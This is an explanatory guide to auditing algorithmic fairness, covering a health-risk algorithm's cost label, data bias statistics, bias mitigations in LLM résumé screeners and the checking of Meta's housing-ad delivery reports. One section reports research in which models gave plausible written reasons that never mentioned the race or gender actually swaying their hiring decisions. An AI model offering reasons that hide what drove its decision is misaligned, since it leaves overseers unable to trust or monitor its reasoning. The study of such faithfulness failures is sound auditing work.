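The algorithm was supposed to identify patients with complex health needs, but its label was the next year's medical costs. A provider that tested it only against costs would have found almost no bias. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year, partly because they had poorer access to care. An algorithm that predicted costs accurately would therefore underestimate their needs.

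Outsiders could have measured the disparity with only the scores and medical records, but Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know the label, the outcome the model was trained to predict, to identify the cause. They then trained new models that differed only in their label and tested them on patients held out of training. When the model predicted total costs, 14.1% of the patients in the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions. The change made the model worse at finding expensive patients, as the highest-risk group's share of all costs fell from 16.5% to 12.1%.

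A larger figure from the study, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5% in the share of Black patients who automatically qualified, often appears without its context. It comes from a simulation that replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally sick at the threshold. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents 46.5% as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but no retrained model achieved it.

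The researchers took their findings to the developer, which confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. Together they tested a label that combined predicted costs with predicted chronic conditions. It reduced one measure of bias by 86% according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, or by 84% according to HealthExec, a trade publication. The new label changed the scores in these tests, but to confirm that patients benefited, an auditor would need to know whether hospitals adopted it and whom they enrolled.

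Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that every audit should record who chose the model's objective, which alternatives they considered and why the chosen measure represents the real goal. Employers know job performance only for the people they hired, but an auditor of the screener would still ask why the provider trained it on recruiters' verdicts instead of job performance.

### Statistics to request about the data

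*Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "data bias profile" that providers could include in the documentation required by the EU's AI Act. The profile contains three statistics, two of which use AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

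**Representation difference** is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's. For the screener's 600 men and 400 women, it is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20.

**Separation difference** is a warning sign of biased labels. It measures whether a model trained on the data finds it harder to tell suitable from unsuitable people in one group:

SD = ½ × [(A_mw − A_wm) + (A_m − A_w)]

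Here A_mw is the probability that the model scores a suitable man above an unsuitable woman, and A_wm is the probability that it scores a suitable woman above an unsuitable man. A_m and A_w are the AUCs among men only and women only. If the four values are 0.90, 0.80, 0.88 and 0.82, the separation difference is 0.08, which means the model separates suitable from unsuitable men more easily than it does for women.

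**Proxy strength** (sAUC in the paper) is the AUC of a separate model that predicts each person's group from the other inputs. If it is close to 1, those inputs still predict an applicant's sex well after it has been deleted, so the deletion hides very little.

An auditor should ask for all three statistics before and after the mitigation. Adding women to the data should reduce the representation difference, correcting labels should reduce the separation difference, and removing proxies should reduce sAUC. Reweighting by the formula above may leave all three unchanged, because the labels and inputs stay the same and the weighted totals are still 600 and 400.

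Ceccon and colleagues tested which problems matter most by damaging the training data of seven datasets and evaluating the resulting models on undamaged data. The table gives three of their results. The gap is the difference between the two groups in the share of positive cases the model correctly identified.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | sAUC | Original gap | Gap with the group removed from training | Gap with 20% of its positive labels made negative | Gap with all of them made negative |
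|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicts high income), women | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| NIH (finds disease in chest X-rays), women | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Folktables (predicts employment), people who are not white | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Removing the disadvantaged group altogether increased the gap significantly in only two of eight comparisons. Wrong labels did far more damage, especially where strong proxies let the model recognise the group and apply the bias to it. In a separate test, removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced unfairness between married and unmarried people in the Adult data, but hardly changed unfairness in Folktables.

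A provider that adds more women to its data has to show that the model improved. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend saving scarce, high-quality records of disadvantaged groups for testing, because these records are often more useful there than in training.

The profile has no thresholds, so an auditor can use it to compare two versions of a dataset but not to declare one acceptable. Nor can an auditor use it to tell biased records from accurate records of a real difference between groups. The separation difference rose with label bias in nearly all the datasets but barely changed in Compas, which contains data on reoffending.

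*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* applies another data measure, AEquity, to the choice of outcome in the health-risk case. The researchers found a clear difference between Black and white patients among those with the highest predicted total costs. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they selected the highest-risk patients by predicted chronic conditions. A developer could have used this comparison to choose a better label in advance, but only if its data included chronic conditions as well as costs.

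The same applies to label bias in general. If the training and test data contain the same wrong labels, a model that repeats the mistakes will look accurate. The auditor should therefore request a second outcome for at least some records, from a source other than the people who supplied the original labels. For the screener, new blind ratings of several hundred old résumés could reveal whether recruiters had undervalued women with career breaks.

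## Checking a mitigation made inside a language model

If the provider rebuilds the screener on a large language model, it can try to reduce bias by instructing the model not to discriminate, fine-tuning it, or editing its activations while it runs. The auditor needs to run the screener with and without each change.

| Mitigation | What the provider must supply | Comparison that isolates its effect | What can spoil the comparison |
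|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Its exact wording, and the full prompt around it, including the employer's text | The same résumés with and without the instruction | A test prompt that is simpler than the employer's |
| Fine-tuning | The old and new weights, or a way to query both, and the training examples | The same résumés and prompt through both versions | A test that resembles the training examples |
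| Activation edit | The code, the layers and strength of the edit, and a switch to turn it off | The same weights, résumés and prompt with the edit on and off | An edit that makes the model more lenient or leaves more decisions blank |

The auditor submits each résumé under a male and a female name, both with and without the instruction. If the screener passes 26% of the male and 31% of the female versions without the instruction, and 27% and 30% with it, the instruction has cut the gap from five percentage points to three. Language models can give different answers to the same request, so the auditor should also repeat some runs unchanged to see how much the gap varies by chance.

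### An instruction that passed the simple test

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested instructions against discrimination on 111 real résumés from people in information technology. They gave each résumé names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, left the qualifications alone, and asked the model whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included one of four instructions:

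- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a warning, with mention of legal consequences, not to favour or penalise any group;
- advice to check for hidden assumptions and unnecessary job requirements;
- a long statement on fair hiring, which rejects favouring candidates by race in either direction.

The simple setting followed earlier studies and gave the model little information about the employer. The realistic setting added the name of a company (Meta, General Motors or Palantir) and a description of its culture from its public careers page. In some runs, it also included an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

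Karvonen and Marks tested four commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet) and four with public weights (Mistral Small 24B, Gemma-2 27B, and Gemma-3 in two sizes). The table shows the gaps in interview rates between Black and white candidates, averaged over the four instructions.

| Setting | Gap in interview rates |
|---|---|
| Simple | About 2 percentage points or less in the public models, and near zero in the commercial ones |
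| Meta's details, public models | Up to 11 points (Mistral) |
| Meta's details, commercial models, answer of only yes or no | 6 to 9 points |
| Meta's details, commercial models, brief reasoning before the answer | No measurable gap |
| The same, plus the order to accept only the top 10% | The gap returned |

The largest average gap in the study was 12 points, and the gap was as high as 15 points for single combinations of model, company and instruction. Every gap favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The gaps stayed about the same size after Karvonen and Marks deleted the passages praising diversity from the text of Meta's careers page.

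An auditor who used the simple setting would have approved the instructions. Testing more résumés in that setting would only have made the wrong answer more precise. In the realistic setting, Mistral recommended interviews for 39.7% of candidates on average. If its 11-point gap was centred on that average, its impact ratio was about 0.76, which is below the 0.8 required by the four-fifths rule.

The realistic prompts still lacked detailed job descriptions, and the models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for a current screener. The reported averages also cover only runs with an instruction, so they show that bias remained but not whether the instructions reduced it.

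### With and without the instruction

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues made that comparison in Japanese in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). They gave five models 60 résumés under 12 pairs of male and female names, with and without an instruction to disregard name and gender. On a ten-point scale, résumés with female names scored 0.162 points higher than those with male names without the instruction and 0.137 points higher with it. Chance could easily explain that change in the gap. They tested only one wording of the instruction, so another might work better.

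Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the female advantage, which was almost guaranteed because the two versions of each résumé were then identical. Real résumés would still contain proxies for sex. GPT-4o also refused 42% of requests when a placeholder replaced the name, so a provider that removes names has to check that every applicant still gets a score.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found two other prompt-based mitigations ineffective in hiring. Most of the models it tested rated women as more hirable but recommended lower pay for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five models each play two kinds of recruiter. In all ten combinations, the average salary estimate was 0.98% to 2.82% higher for the male version of a résumé. Part of that difference came from descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men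 and "empathetic" for women. If the screener also suggests salaries, the auditor has to test those suggestions separately from its interview decisions.

*Beyond Bias Scores* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests several ways to reduce age stereotypes in the model Qwen2.5-7B. A one-line prompt lowered the share of stereotyped answers by 11.3 percentage points, more than any activation edit did on its own. But over half of that reduction came from the model answering "unknown" more often.

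### Why the written reasoning did not reveal the bias

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor may not find evidence of bias there. Karvonen and Marks examined the commercial models' reasoning in conditions where the decisions were clearly biased. They searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet, which had special training in reasoning, in a setting where it favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender, and they found no acknowledgement of this in its reasoning.

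In one case, the résumé described a long IT career in the military. When the name on it was Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview because "the core IT skills are transferable". When the name was Todd Baker, the model rejected the same résumé, partly for a lack of experience at modern technology companies. Each explanation looks reasonable alone, so a reader can see the problem only by comparing them.

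Karvonen and Marks suggest that a model doesn't need to work through steps to screen a résumé, so it can give a plausible justification for a decision that other factors determined. Most résumés contain enough strengths and weaknesses to support either answer. On a problem that the model can solve only step by step, the written steps may be more informative about how it reached its answer.

Other studies found written reasoning unreliable. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models sometimes argue for "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked whether Y is bigger than X. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was not highly correlated with bias in the answers. Asking for reasons may not make decisions fairer either. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026),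 a hiring study set in Singapore, brief explanations slightly increased the average bias when models compared two candidates directly.

Models also differ in how often they mention a given factor. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found that Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, while GPT-4.1 did so in 6%. Grok sometimes mentioned such a factor only to dismiss it as irrelevant. An auditor can use a mention of race as a reason to run a paired test, but can't treat the lack of a mention as evidence that race had no influence.

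### Fine-tuning: old weights against new

A fine-tuned model may do well on examples like those in its training and badly on others. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several mitigations on two stereotype tests, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both tests measure how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, and a score of 50% is neutral. The table gives the gender results for Llama3-8B.

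| Version of Llama3-8B | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.3% | 60.3% |
| Fine-tuned on anti-stereotyped sentences | 69.1% | 40.1% |
| Fine-tuned with Liu and colleagues' method | 54.7% | 49.6% |

The second version was still biased toward stereotypes on one test but toward their opposites on the other. An auditor with only one of these results would have misjudged it. The fine-tuning examples came from StereoSet, so CrowS-Pairs was the more independent test.

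Liu and colleagues' method trains the model to forget stereotyped sentences and retain anti-stereotyped ones. Too much of this training can reverse a bias, so the method checks the score during training and, if the score falls below 50%, swaps the two sets of sentences. The provider of a fine-tuned screener should report both the size of the remaining gap and which group it favours.

The auditor also has to check what else the training damaged. Liu and colleagues measured how often each model ranked a meaningful sentence above an irrelevant one. For Llama3-8B, their method lowered this score by 0.4 points, while BiasEdit, a rival method that edits the model's weights, lowered it by 26. An auditor would not see that drop if the provider reported only the stereotype score.

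Results for one group may not carry over to others. *A Comprehensive Study of Implicit and Explicit Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) found that fine-tuning reduced bias, but that gender bias consistently remained worse than other kinds. These benchmarks measure preferences between sentences rather than hiring decisions, so a good score doesn't replace testing résumés in the employer's own prompt.

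Sometimes the new weights are active only part of the time. *Acmite* (2026) describes an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained to reduce gender bias. The system compares each input with a list of stereotypes and uses the adapter only if the closest match reaches a threshold:

adapter on if s(x) ≥ τ

Here s(x) is the similarity between the input x and the nearest stereotype, and τ is the threshold. Routing inputs this way avoids unnecessary changes to unrelated tasks. But if the screener worked this way, an auditor who submitted openly stereotyped sentences would test the adapted model, while an ordinary résumé might go to the original one. The provider would have to supply the list of stereotypes, the threshold, and a log of which model each résumé went to.

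### Editing the activations

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the information about race and gender inside the four public models. Their edit leaves the weights unchanged and alters the activations each time the model runs. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, or vector, and the edit relies on finding a direction among these vectors that tracks race or gender. It works as follows:

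1. **Average each group.** The researchers ran the model on artificial examples that differed in race or gender, and averaged the activations at each layer. For gender, call the two averages m₁ and m₂.
2. **Find the direction.** They subtracted one average from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation, σ, plus a tiny constant, ε, which prevents division by zero: d = (m₁ − m₂) / (σ + ε). They then scaled d to a length of 1 and called the result u.
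3. **Find the midpoint.** The product m₁·u measures how far the first group's average lies along the direction. The neutral point is halfway between the two groups: b = ½(m₁·u + m₂·u).
4. **Move every activation to the midpoint.** As the model reads a résumé, the edit replaces each activation vector v with v′ = v − (v·u − b)u. It does this for both race and gender, at every layer and for every token, the word or piece of a word that the model processes.

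Suppose the male average is 4 along the gender direction and the female average is −2, so the midpoint is 1. If one résumé produces an activation at 3.5 and another produces one at −2.5, the edit subtracts 2.5 from the first along that direction and adds 3.5 to the second. Both activations end up at 1, and their components at right angles to the direction stay the same.

With the edit on, the gaps in the realistic settings were usually under 1 percentage point and always under 2.5. The table shows some of the edit's side effects. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the interview rates are averages over all candidates in the realistic setting.

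| Model | MMLU score, edit off and on | Interview rate, edit off and on |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% and 79.8% | 39.7% and 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% and 75.2% | 79.6% and 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% and 76.2% | 83.1% and 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% and 69.5% | 53.5% and 67.0% |

MMLU scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. Interview rates changed by at most 1.8 points in the simple setting. Karvonen and Marks attribute the larger changes in the realistic setting mainly to correcting bias, but this can't fully explain the rise of 13.5 points for Gemma-3 12B. Even if the race and gender gaps had both been 12 points, raising everyone to the rate of the most favoured group would have added only about 12 points to the average. The edit probably also made this model more lenient, which can narrow a gap just as a lower passing score does. The auditor should therefore again compare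 the two conditions with equal numbers selected.

### Controls for an edit

Li and colleagues ran two useful controls. In the first, they ran the editing code at zero strength to check that the code itself changed nothing. In the second, they edited the activations along a random direction, as a placebo. On questions about age, neither control changed the share of stereotyped answers by more than 0.1 percentage points. If a random edit had reduced bias as much as the real one, the provider could not have attributed the reduction to the gender direction.

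Their main finding is that an edit can improve a bias score just by making the model answer less often. They used BBQ, a test that asks questions about two people. Some questions give too little information, and the right answer is "unknown". The bias score for these questions is:

score = share answered with a person × (2 × share of those answers that fit the stereotype − 1)

If a model names a person 90% of the time and 70% of those answers fit the stereotype, the score is 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. If an edit halves how often the model names a person, the score falls to 0.18. The bias appears to have halved, although 70% of the answers that name a person still fit the stereotype.

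Li and colleagues' edit to Qwen2.5-7B lowered this score in all 11 categories of bias. On questions that gave enough information to answer, it reduced stereotyping in only eight. In a test of 1,500 such questions, 20.8% of the answers wrongly switched to "unknown". The same type of edit to Llama-3.2-3B reduced stereotyped preferences in all six categories tested, with hardly any increase in "unknown" answers. An auditor could not have predicted from a description of the method which result to expect. For the screener, the auditor should count refusals and blank decisions for each group, with the edit on and off.

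### A better output test or access to the inside

Karvonen and Marks discovered that the instructions had failed by sending more realistic prompts and reading the answers, which any auditor with black-box access could do. Arcuschin and colleagues later reached a similar result with an automated system. It uses a language model to propose factors that might matter, then creates pairs of inputs that differ in one factor and tests whether the decisions change. On Karvonen and Marks's résumés, it found bias in favour of women in five of seven models and in favour of candidates with Black-sounding names in five. The gaps were mostly 3 to 5 points, smaller than in the original study, and all the models wrote out their reasoning.

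The instructions' failure therefore supports better output tests rather than access to weights. But the failure appeared only when the prompt included details such as the company description and the selection rules, and an auditor needs the real text to write a realistic prompt. The provider or the employer holds that text, along with any other instructions the screener receives.

Internal access did help explain the bias. In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks removed candidates' names and added a college affiliation. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. The outputs alone could not rule out a preference for something else about the colleges, such as their prestige or academic focus. But the edit greatly reduced the gap, even though its race direction came from examples unrelated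 to these colleges. This is good evidence that the models were inferring race.

Access to the weights also made the edit possible, but the researchers still needed realistic tests. They looked inside models that seemed fair in the simple setting for signs that bias would appear under realistic conditions, and found a suggestive pattern in a small number of models. Their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

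### What a probe can show

A probe, like the one in Casper and colleagues' example of the flattering chatbot, is a classifier trained on a model's activations. If it can predict applicants' sex from the model's activations on résumés outside the probe's training data, the activations contain that information, even if the résumés never state it.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, trained probes on hospital discharge notes, only 4.3% of which mentioned the patient's race. They first used a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of features. A single feature distinguished Black from white patients with an AUC of 0.63 in one Gemma-2 model and 0.72 in a larger one (0.5 is chance). The feature activated on phrases such as "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine and incarceration.

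A model may contain information that has no effect on its decisions, so the next step is to change that information and see whether the decisions change. When Ahsan and Wallace strengthened the feature, the share of patients that the models judged likely to become belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. None of the models' written explanations mentioned race. The increases show that the feature can influence the answer, but not that it does so at its normal strength.

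*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) identified a direction in model activations that tracks how expert a person seems to the model, and showed that moving activations along it changed hiring decisions. On 111 IT résumés, activations along this direction differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. An auditor should not report this as discrimination, but it is a reason to test further, because one of the three models recommended hiring 95.3% of candidates, which left little room for a gap in hiring rates. A more selective prompt might produce one.

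A failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, since the probe may be too simple or the auditor may have looked at the wrong layer. An edit can also change the model's output without removing the information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested ways to switch a model's output from one gender to the other. Adding a vector to the activations of Llama-2-7B made words for the new gender more likely than words for the old one in 92.6% of cases, but new probes recovered the original gender with a score of 99.3%, up from 78.1% before the edit. The paper's own method reduced the score only to 63.3%. A provider that claims to have erased gender should therefore let the auditor train new probes on the edited activations, rather than rely on an old probe that no longer works.

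### Why some edits fail

Xia (2025), in *Beyond Hidden-Layer Manipulation*, reports very different results from activation edits. Xia edited the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and asked the models to choose one of three answers, A, B or C. With the edit on, 97% of outputs were invalid. Xia concludes that such edits conflict with the models' safety training, and recommends instead adjusting the scores that a model gives to possible next words.

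Xia shifted the activations at one layer by one to ten times the average difference between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped prompts. Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and moved each activation only to the midpoint. They had also tried a cruder edit that set the position along the direction to zero, but it stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

Fuentes and Mueller shifted activations at one middle layer of Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to one of Xia's models, and still got readable answers, so Xia's result does not show that all such edits are unstable. The 97% failure rate may have come from Xia's particular design, since even the weakest setting failed. But the result does show that an auditor can't approve an edit just because a similar one worked on another model.

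Milder failures are harder to spot. *LoRA for Gender-Inclusive Rewriting and Activation Steering for Counter-Narrative Generation* (2026) used an edit to make Gemma-3-4B counter stereotypes, and sorted 47 outputs by type of failure. Five kept some of the original bias, four were unstable and two were repetitive. One reply to "Boys are careless" was that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility. A test that measured only the gap between groups would have passed this reply, because it extends the insult to everyone.

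Ahsan and Wallace asked a model to invent patients with a history of cocaine abuse, and 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and removing the race feature reduced it to 46%. Removing the feature worked less well in more realistic tasks based on patients' notes.

None of these 2026 studies repeated Karvonen and Marks's edit on their résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed the direction of the bias, and Hoffstedde and colleagues confirmed that an instruction may not remove it. The evidence that the edit works in hiring still comes from one study, which tested four models and did not compare the edit with fine-tuning. A provider that relies on such an edit should supply results from its own model and prompts. If the screener runs on another company's model over the internet, the auditor should ask how the provider edited the activations,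 because that normally requires access to the weights.

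## Recomputing a provider's fairness figures: Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 Meta settled a US lawsuit over how it delivered housing advertisements. According to the Justice Department's online case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the main allegation was that the algorithms that chose which Facebook users received these ads relied partly on characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects, such as race and sex. Meta denied any wrongdoing. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, gave up one of its targeting tools for housing ads, and agreed to build a bias mitigation called the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

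The settlement also required Meta to report on the VRS every four months, and an independent reviewer to check each report. Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse, and the Justice Department agreed. Guidehouse had figures for Meta's real housing ads, but depended on Meta to supply them. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the VRS without Meta's help by buying their own ads. They also point out that Meta pays Guidehouse.

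### How the system changes who sees an ad

An advertiser chooses whom an ad may reach, such as adults near a certain city. When one of those people uses Facebook, Instagram or Messenger, the ads aimed at that person compete in an automatic auction. Imana and colleagues give the formula that ranks them:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. Meta usually also sets the bid, within the advertiser's budget. If Meta's model predicts that women are more likely than men to click on an ad for a flat, more women will see it, even though the advertiser aimed it at both.

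The VRS corrects such an imbalance by changing the bid. Suppose an ad has a bid of 10, an estimated action rate of 0.02 for a particular man, and a quality score of 0.05. Its total value is 0.25, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.28. If men have seen the ad too rarely so far, the VRS might raise the bid to 12. This raises the total value to 0.29, and the man sees the ad. The VRS can also lower bids for people in a group that has seen the ad too often.

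The component that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of the imbalance, but not the person's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustment is likely to reduce the imbalance.

### Variance and coverage

Meta (2023) announced the VRS as a way to help ensure an equitable distribution of ads. The settlement makes that claim testable by comparing two audiences. The eligible audience for an ad is everyone who fits the advertiser's choices and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people in that group who saw the ad.

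Both audiences are measured in impressions, and one impression is one display of an ad to one person. Suppose the eligible audience contains 500 men and 500 women, and over the month the men saw an average of 300 ads each and the women 200. The men then count as 60% of the eligible audience, so a housing ad matches this audience perfectly if 60% of its impressions go to men.

The settlement calls the mismatch "variance", which is not the variance of ordinary statistics:

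variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |eligible share − actual share|

If 51% of the ad's impressions go to men and 49% to women, its variance is ½ × (|0.60 − 0.51| + |0.40 − 0.49|) = 0.09, or 9%. To match the eligible audience, 9% of the impressions would have to move from women to men. For race, the sum covers four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

Coverage is the percentage of housing ads with a variance no higher than a threshold. The settlement uses thresholds of 10% and 5%, and the ad in the example would count toward coverage only at 10%. In January 2023 Meta and the Justice Department agreed on coverage targets that rose in three steps. For estimated race at the 10% threshold, among ads with at least 300 impressions, the target was 69.7% by the end of April 2023, 74.0% by the end of August and 80.1% by the end of December, where it stayed.

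These targets specify the groups, the measure and the population, but not a baseline. Meta could therefore meet them all without anyone establishing how much of the result the VRS caused.

### Testing the calculation on invented users

Guidehouse could not recalculate Meta's figures from individual records, because none were available. Meta doesn't store users' race, and it assembles each eligible audience only briefly, takes a sample and lets the rest go. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) of 28 June, the fourth report in a series with the same title, describes how the firm used synthetic data to test Meta's method:

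1. Guidehouse created 10 million invented users, each with a surname, a postcode and a sex. It drew the surnames from US census frequencies and put more users in the more populous postcodes.
2. It created 10,000 invented housing ads and assigned users and impressions to them, aiming for a spread of variance like the one in Meta's previous results.
3. It divided the data into ten days of delivery. Meta ran its own sampling and race estimation on the data, 30 times each.
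4. Guidehouse did the same calculations with its own program and compared the results.

Meta measures an eligible audience from a daily sample of up to 6,000 users per ad. In the synthetic data, women made up 56.66% of the full eligible audience and the same share of Meta's and Guidehouse's samples, so the sampling favoured neither sex. Sampling made Meta's results look slightly worse than they were. For sex at the 5% threshold, coverage was 85.71% in the full data and 83.94% in Meta's samples.

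Meta estimates race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which uses a person's surname and postcode to calculate the probability that they belong to each group. Meta accepts an estimate if its probability exceeds 50%. The two programs put almost the same number of users in each group, and the largest relative difference was about 0.02%.

This agreement shows that both programs did the same calculation, but not that the estimates are right. Guidehouse assigned postcodes to its invented users without regard to race, so the data lacked the real link between race and place that the method depends on. Imana and colleagues warn that errors in estimated race may make disparities look smaller than they are.

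Meta also adds random noise to the counts by race, to stop anyone from working out an individual's race from them. The noise made results for single ads unreliable. Over Meta's 30 runs on identical data, the variance of one ad ranged from 1.67% to 12.47%. Coverage at the 5% threshold was much steadier, ranging from 54.23% to 54.95%. The noise also made Meta look worse, since coverage without it was 57.98%.

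Meta explained that noise raises a small variance more than a large one. Noise can only create a mismatch when an ad matches its eligible audience exactly, but it is about as likely to shrink a large mismatch as to widen it. The effect on coverage depends on how many ads lie close to a threshold. In Meta's real data, more ads lay just below each threshold than just above it, so Guidehouse expected the noise to push more ads out of compliance than into it.

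Synthetic data suited this test because Guidehouse was checking whether Meta's program gives the right answer when that answer is already known. Zaccour and colleagues found that synthetic records hid real disparities, but Guidehouse was not using the invented users to estimate how Meta treats real ones. The same method would work for the résumé screener. An auditor could invent 5,000 men, of whom 1,400 pass, and 5,000 women, of whom 1,260 pass, and ask the provider to run its fairness calculation on them. If the program returned anything other than 0.90, the auditor would have found a mistake without seeing a real applicant. The auditor could also include awkward cases, such as people who applied twice or left the question about sex blank.

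### The fault that the test uncovered

The synthetic test was most useful for indirectly leading Meta to a fault in its sampling software. While examining the results for late 2023, Meta noticed that its real system requested 6,000 users per sample, whereas the test had used 5,000. It then discovered that the software often returned too few users. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* of 1 March 2024 gives the figures for 24 November to 31 December 2023.

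| Share of the requested users that the software returned | Share of samples |
|---|---|
| All of them | 73.2% |
| At least 75% | 89.8% |
| At least 50% | 98.9% |

Meta had designed the system to raise an alert if more than 1% of a day's samples fell below 75%. Over these five weeks, about 10% of samples did.

Guidehouse concluded that the fault had not affected compliance, partly because more than 99.7% of the samples still had at least 385 users. With a random sample of 385, an estimated percentage is within five percentage points of the true value 95% of the time. This standard is lenient when the threshold is 5%, because an error of that size could move an ad across it. For ads that ran for a while, errors on different days would partly cancel out. For the smallest samples, Guidehouse estimated the greatest possible effect on coverage and found it smaller than the amount by which Meta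 had exceeded its targets. But data on sample sizes existed only from 24 November, so Guidehouse had to extrapolate to the rest of the four months.

Meta replaced the faulty software on 16 January 2024. The episode is a good argument for making a provider run its system on an auditor's data, because questions about the results led Meta's own staff to examine the real system. It also shows that a test can use different settings from the system it is meant to check, so an auditor should obtain the settings of both.

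### Recalculating the results for January to April 2024

For the second part of the verification, Meta supplied a file with one row per housing ad. Each row had a coded identifier, the ad's dates, and the eligible and actual impressions for each group. Guidehouse used these totals to calculate each ad's variance, and then calculated the coverage. Its results matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point on all eight targets. The table gives the results for the four targets that apply to ads with at least 300 impressions.

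| Group and threshold | Target | Reported by Meta and recalculated by Guidehouse | After worst-case adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 81.9% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 58.4% |

The adjustments covered three problems. Their effects on estimated race at the 10% threshold show how thin the margin became.

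| Adjustment | Coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| Add 30,063 ads that Meta had left out | 80.5% |
| Count ads with very small samples as failures | 81.3% |
| Count ads with inconsistent totals as failures | 81.2% |
| All three | 80.3% |

The omitted ads belonged to more than one special category, such as housing and credit. The VRS had processed them, but Meta had left them out of its compliance calculation. They must have met the threshold less often than the other ads, since adding them lowered coverage. Guidehouse learned of them from Meta in May 2024. The synthetic test could not have revealed the omission because its invented ads had no category labels.

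The totals were inconsistent because Meta did not know every user's sex or postcode, and because it did not estimate race in very small postcodes or for audiences of fewer than ten people. An ad could therefore have many more impressions when counted by sex than by race, or the reverse. Guidehouse treated an ad as a failure if the two totals differed by more than 20%.

After these adjustments, Meta was 0.2 percentage points above the target. "Worst-case" refers only to the three problems, and other choices could have moved the result by more than 0.2 points. One is the 50% cut-off for estimating race, which Guidehouse judged reasonable because research and industry practice support it. Guidehouse tried 60% on the synthetic data but compared the outcome with Meta's noisy results, so the comparison mixed the effects of the cut-off and the noise. The two effects can be separated using Guidehouse's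 other figures. Without noise, coverage at the 10% threshold was 89.07% with a cut-off of 50% and 88.50% with a cut-off of 60%, a fall of 0.57 points. If the real data had responded in the same way, the stricter cut-off would have put Meta below the target. However, the noise lowered coverage by 0.59 points in the same test, so the true figure could equally have been higher than the reported one.

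### What the reviewer could not see

Guidehouse's recalculation matched Meta's figures exactly, which confirmed the arithmetic but not the counts Meta supplied. The results would also have matched if those counts were false. Neither Guidehouse nor Imana and colleagues allege that they were, but Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data. It also ran no ads of its own, though doing so is one way to test whether supplied data are genuine.

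The file also left out cost and the number of different people who saw each ad, both of which matter to advertisers and users. It did record how often each group saw an ad, but Guidehouse could not have used that to distinguish an ad that met the target by reaching fewer people at a higher price from one that met it by reaching more people.

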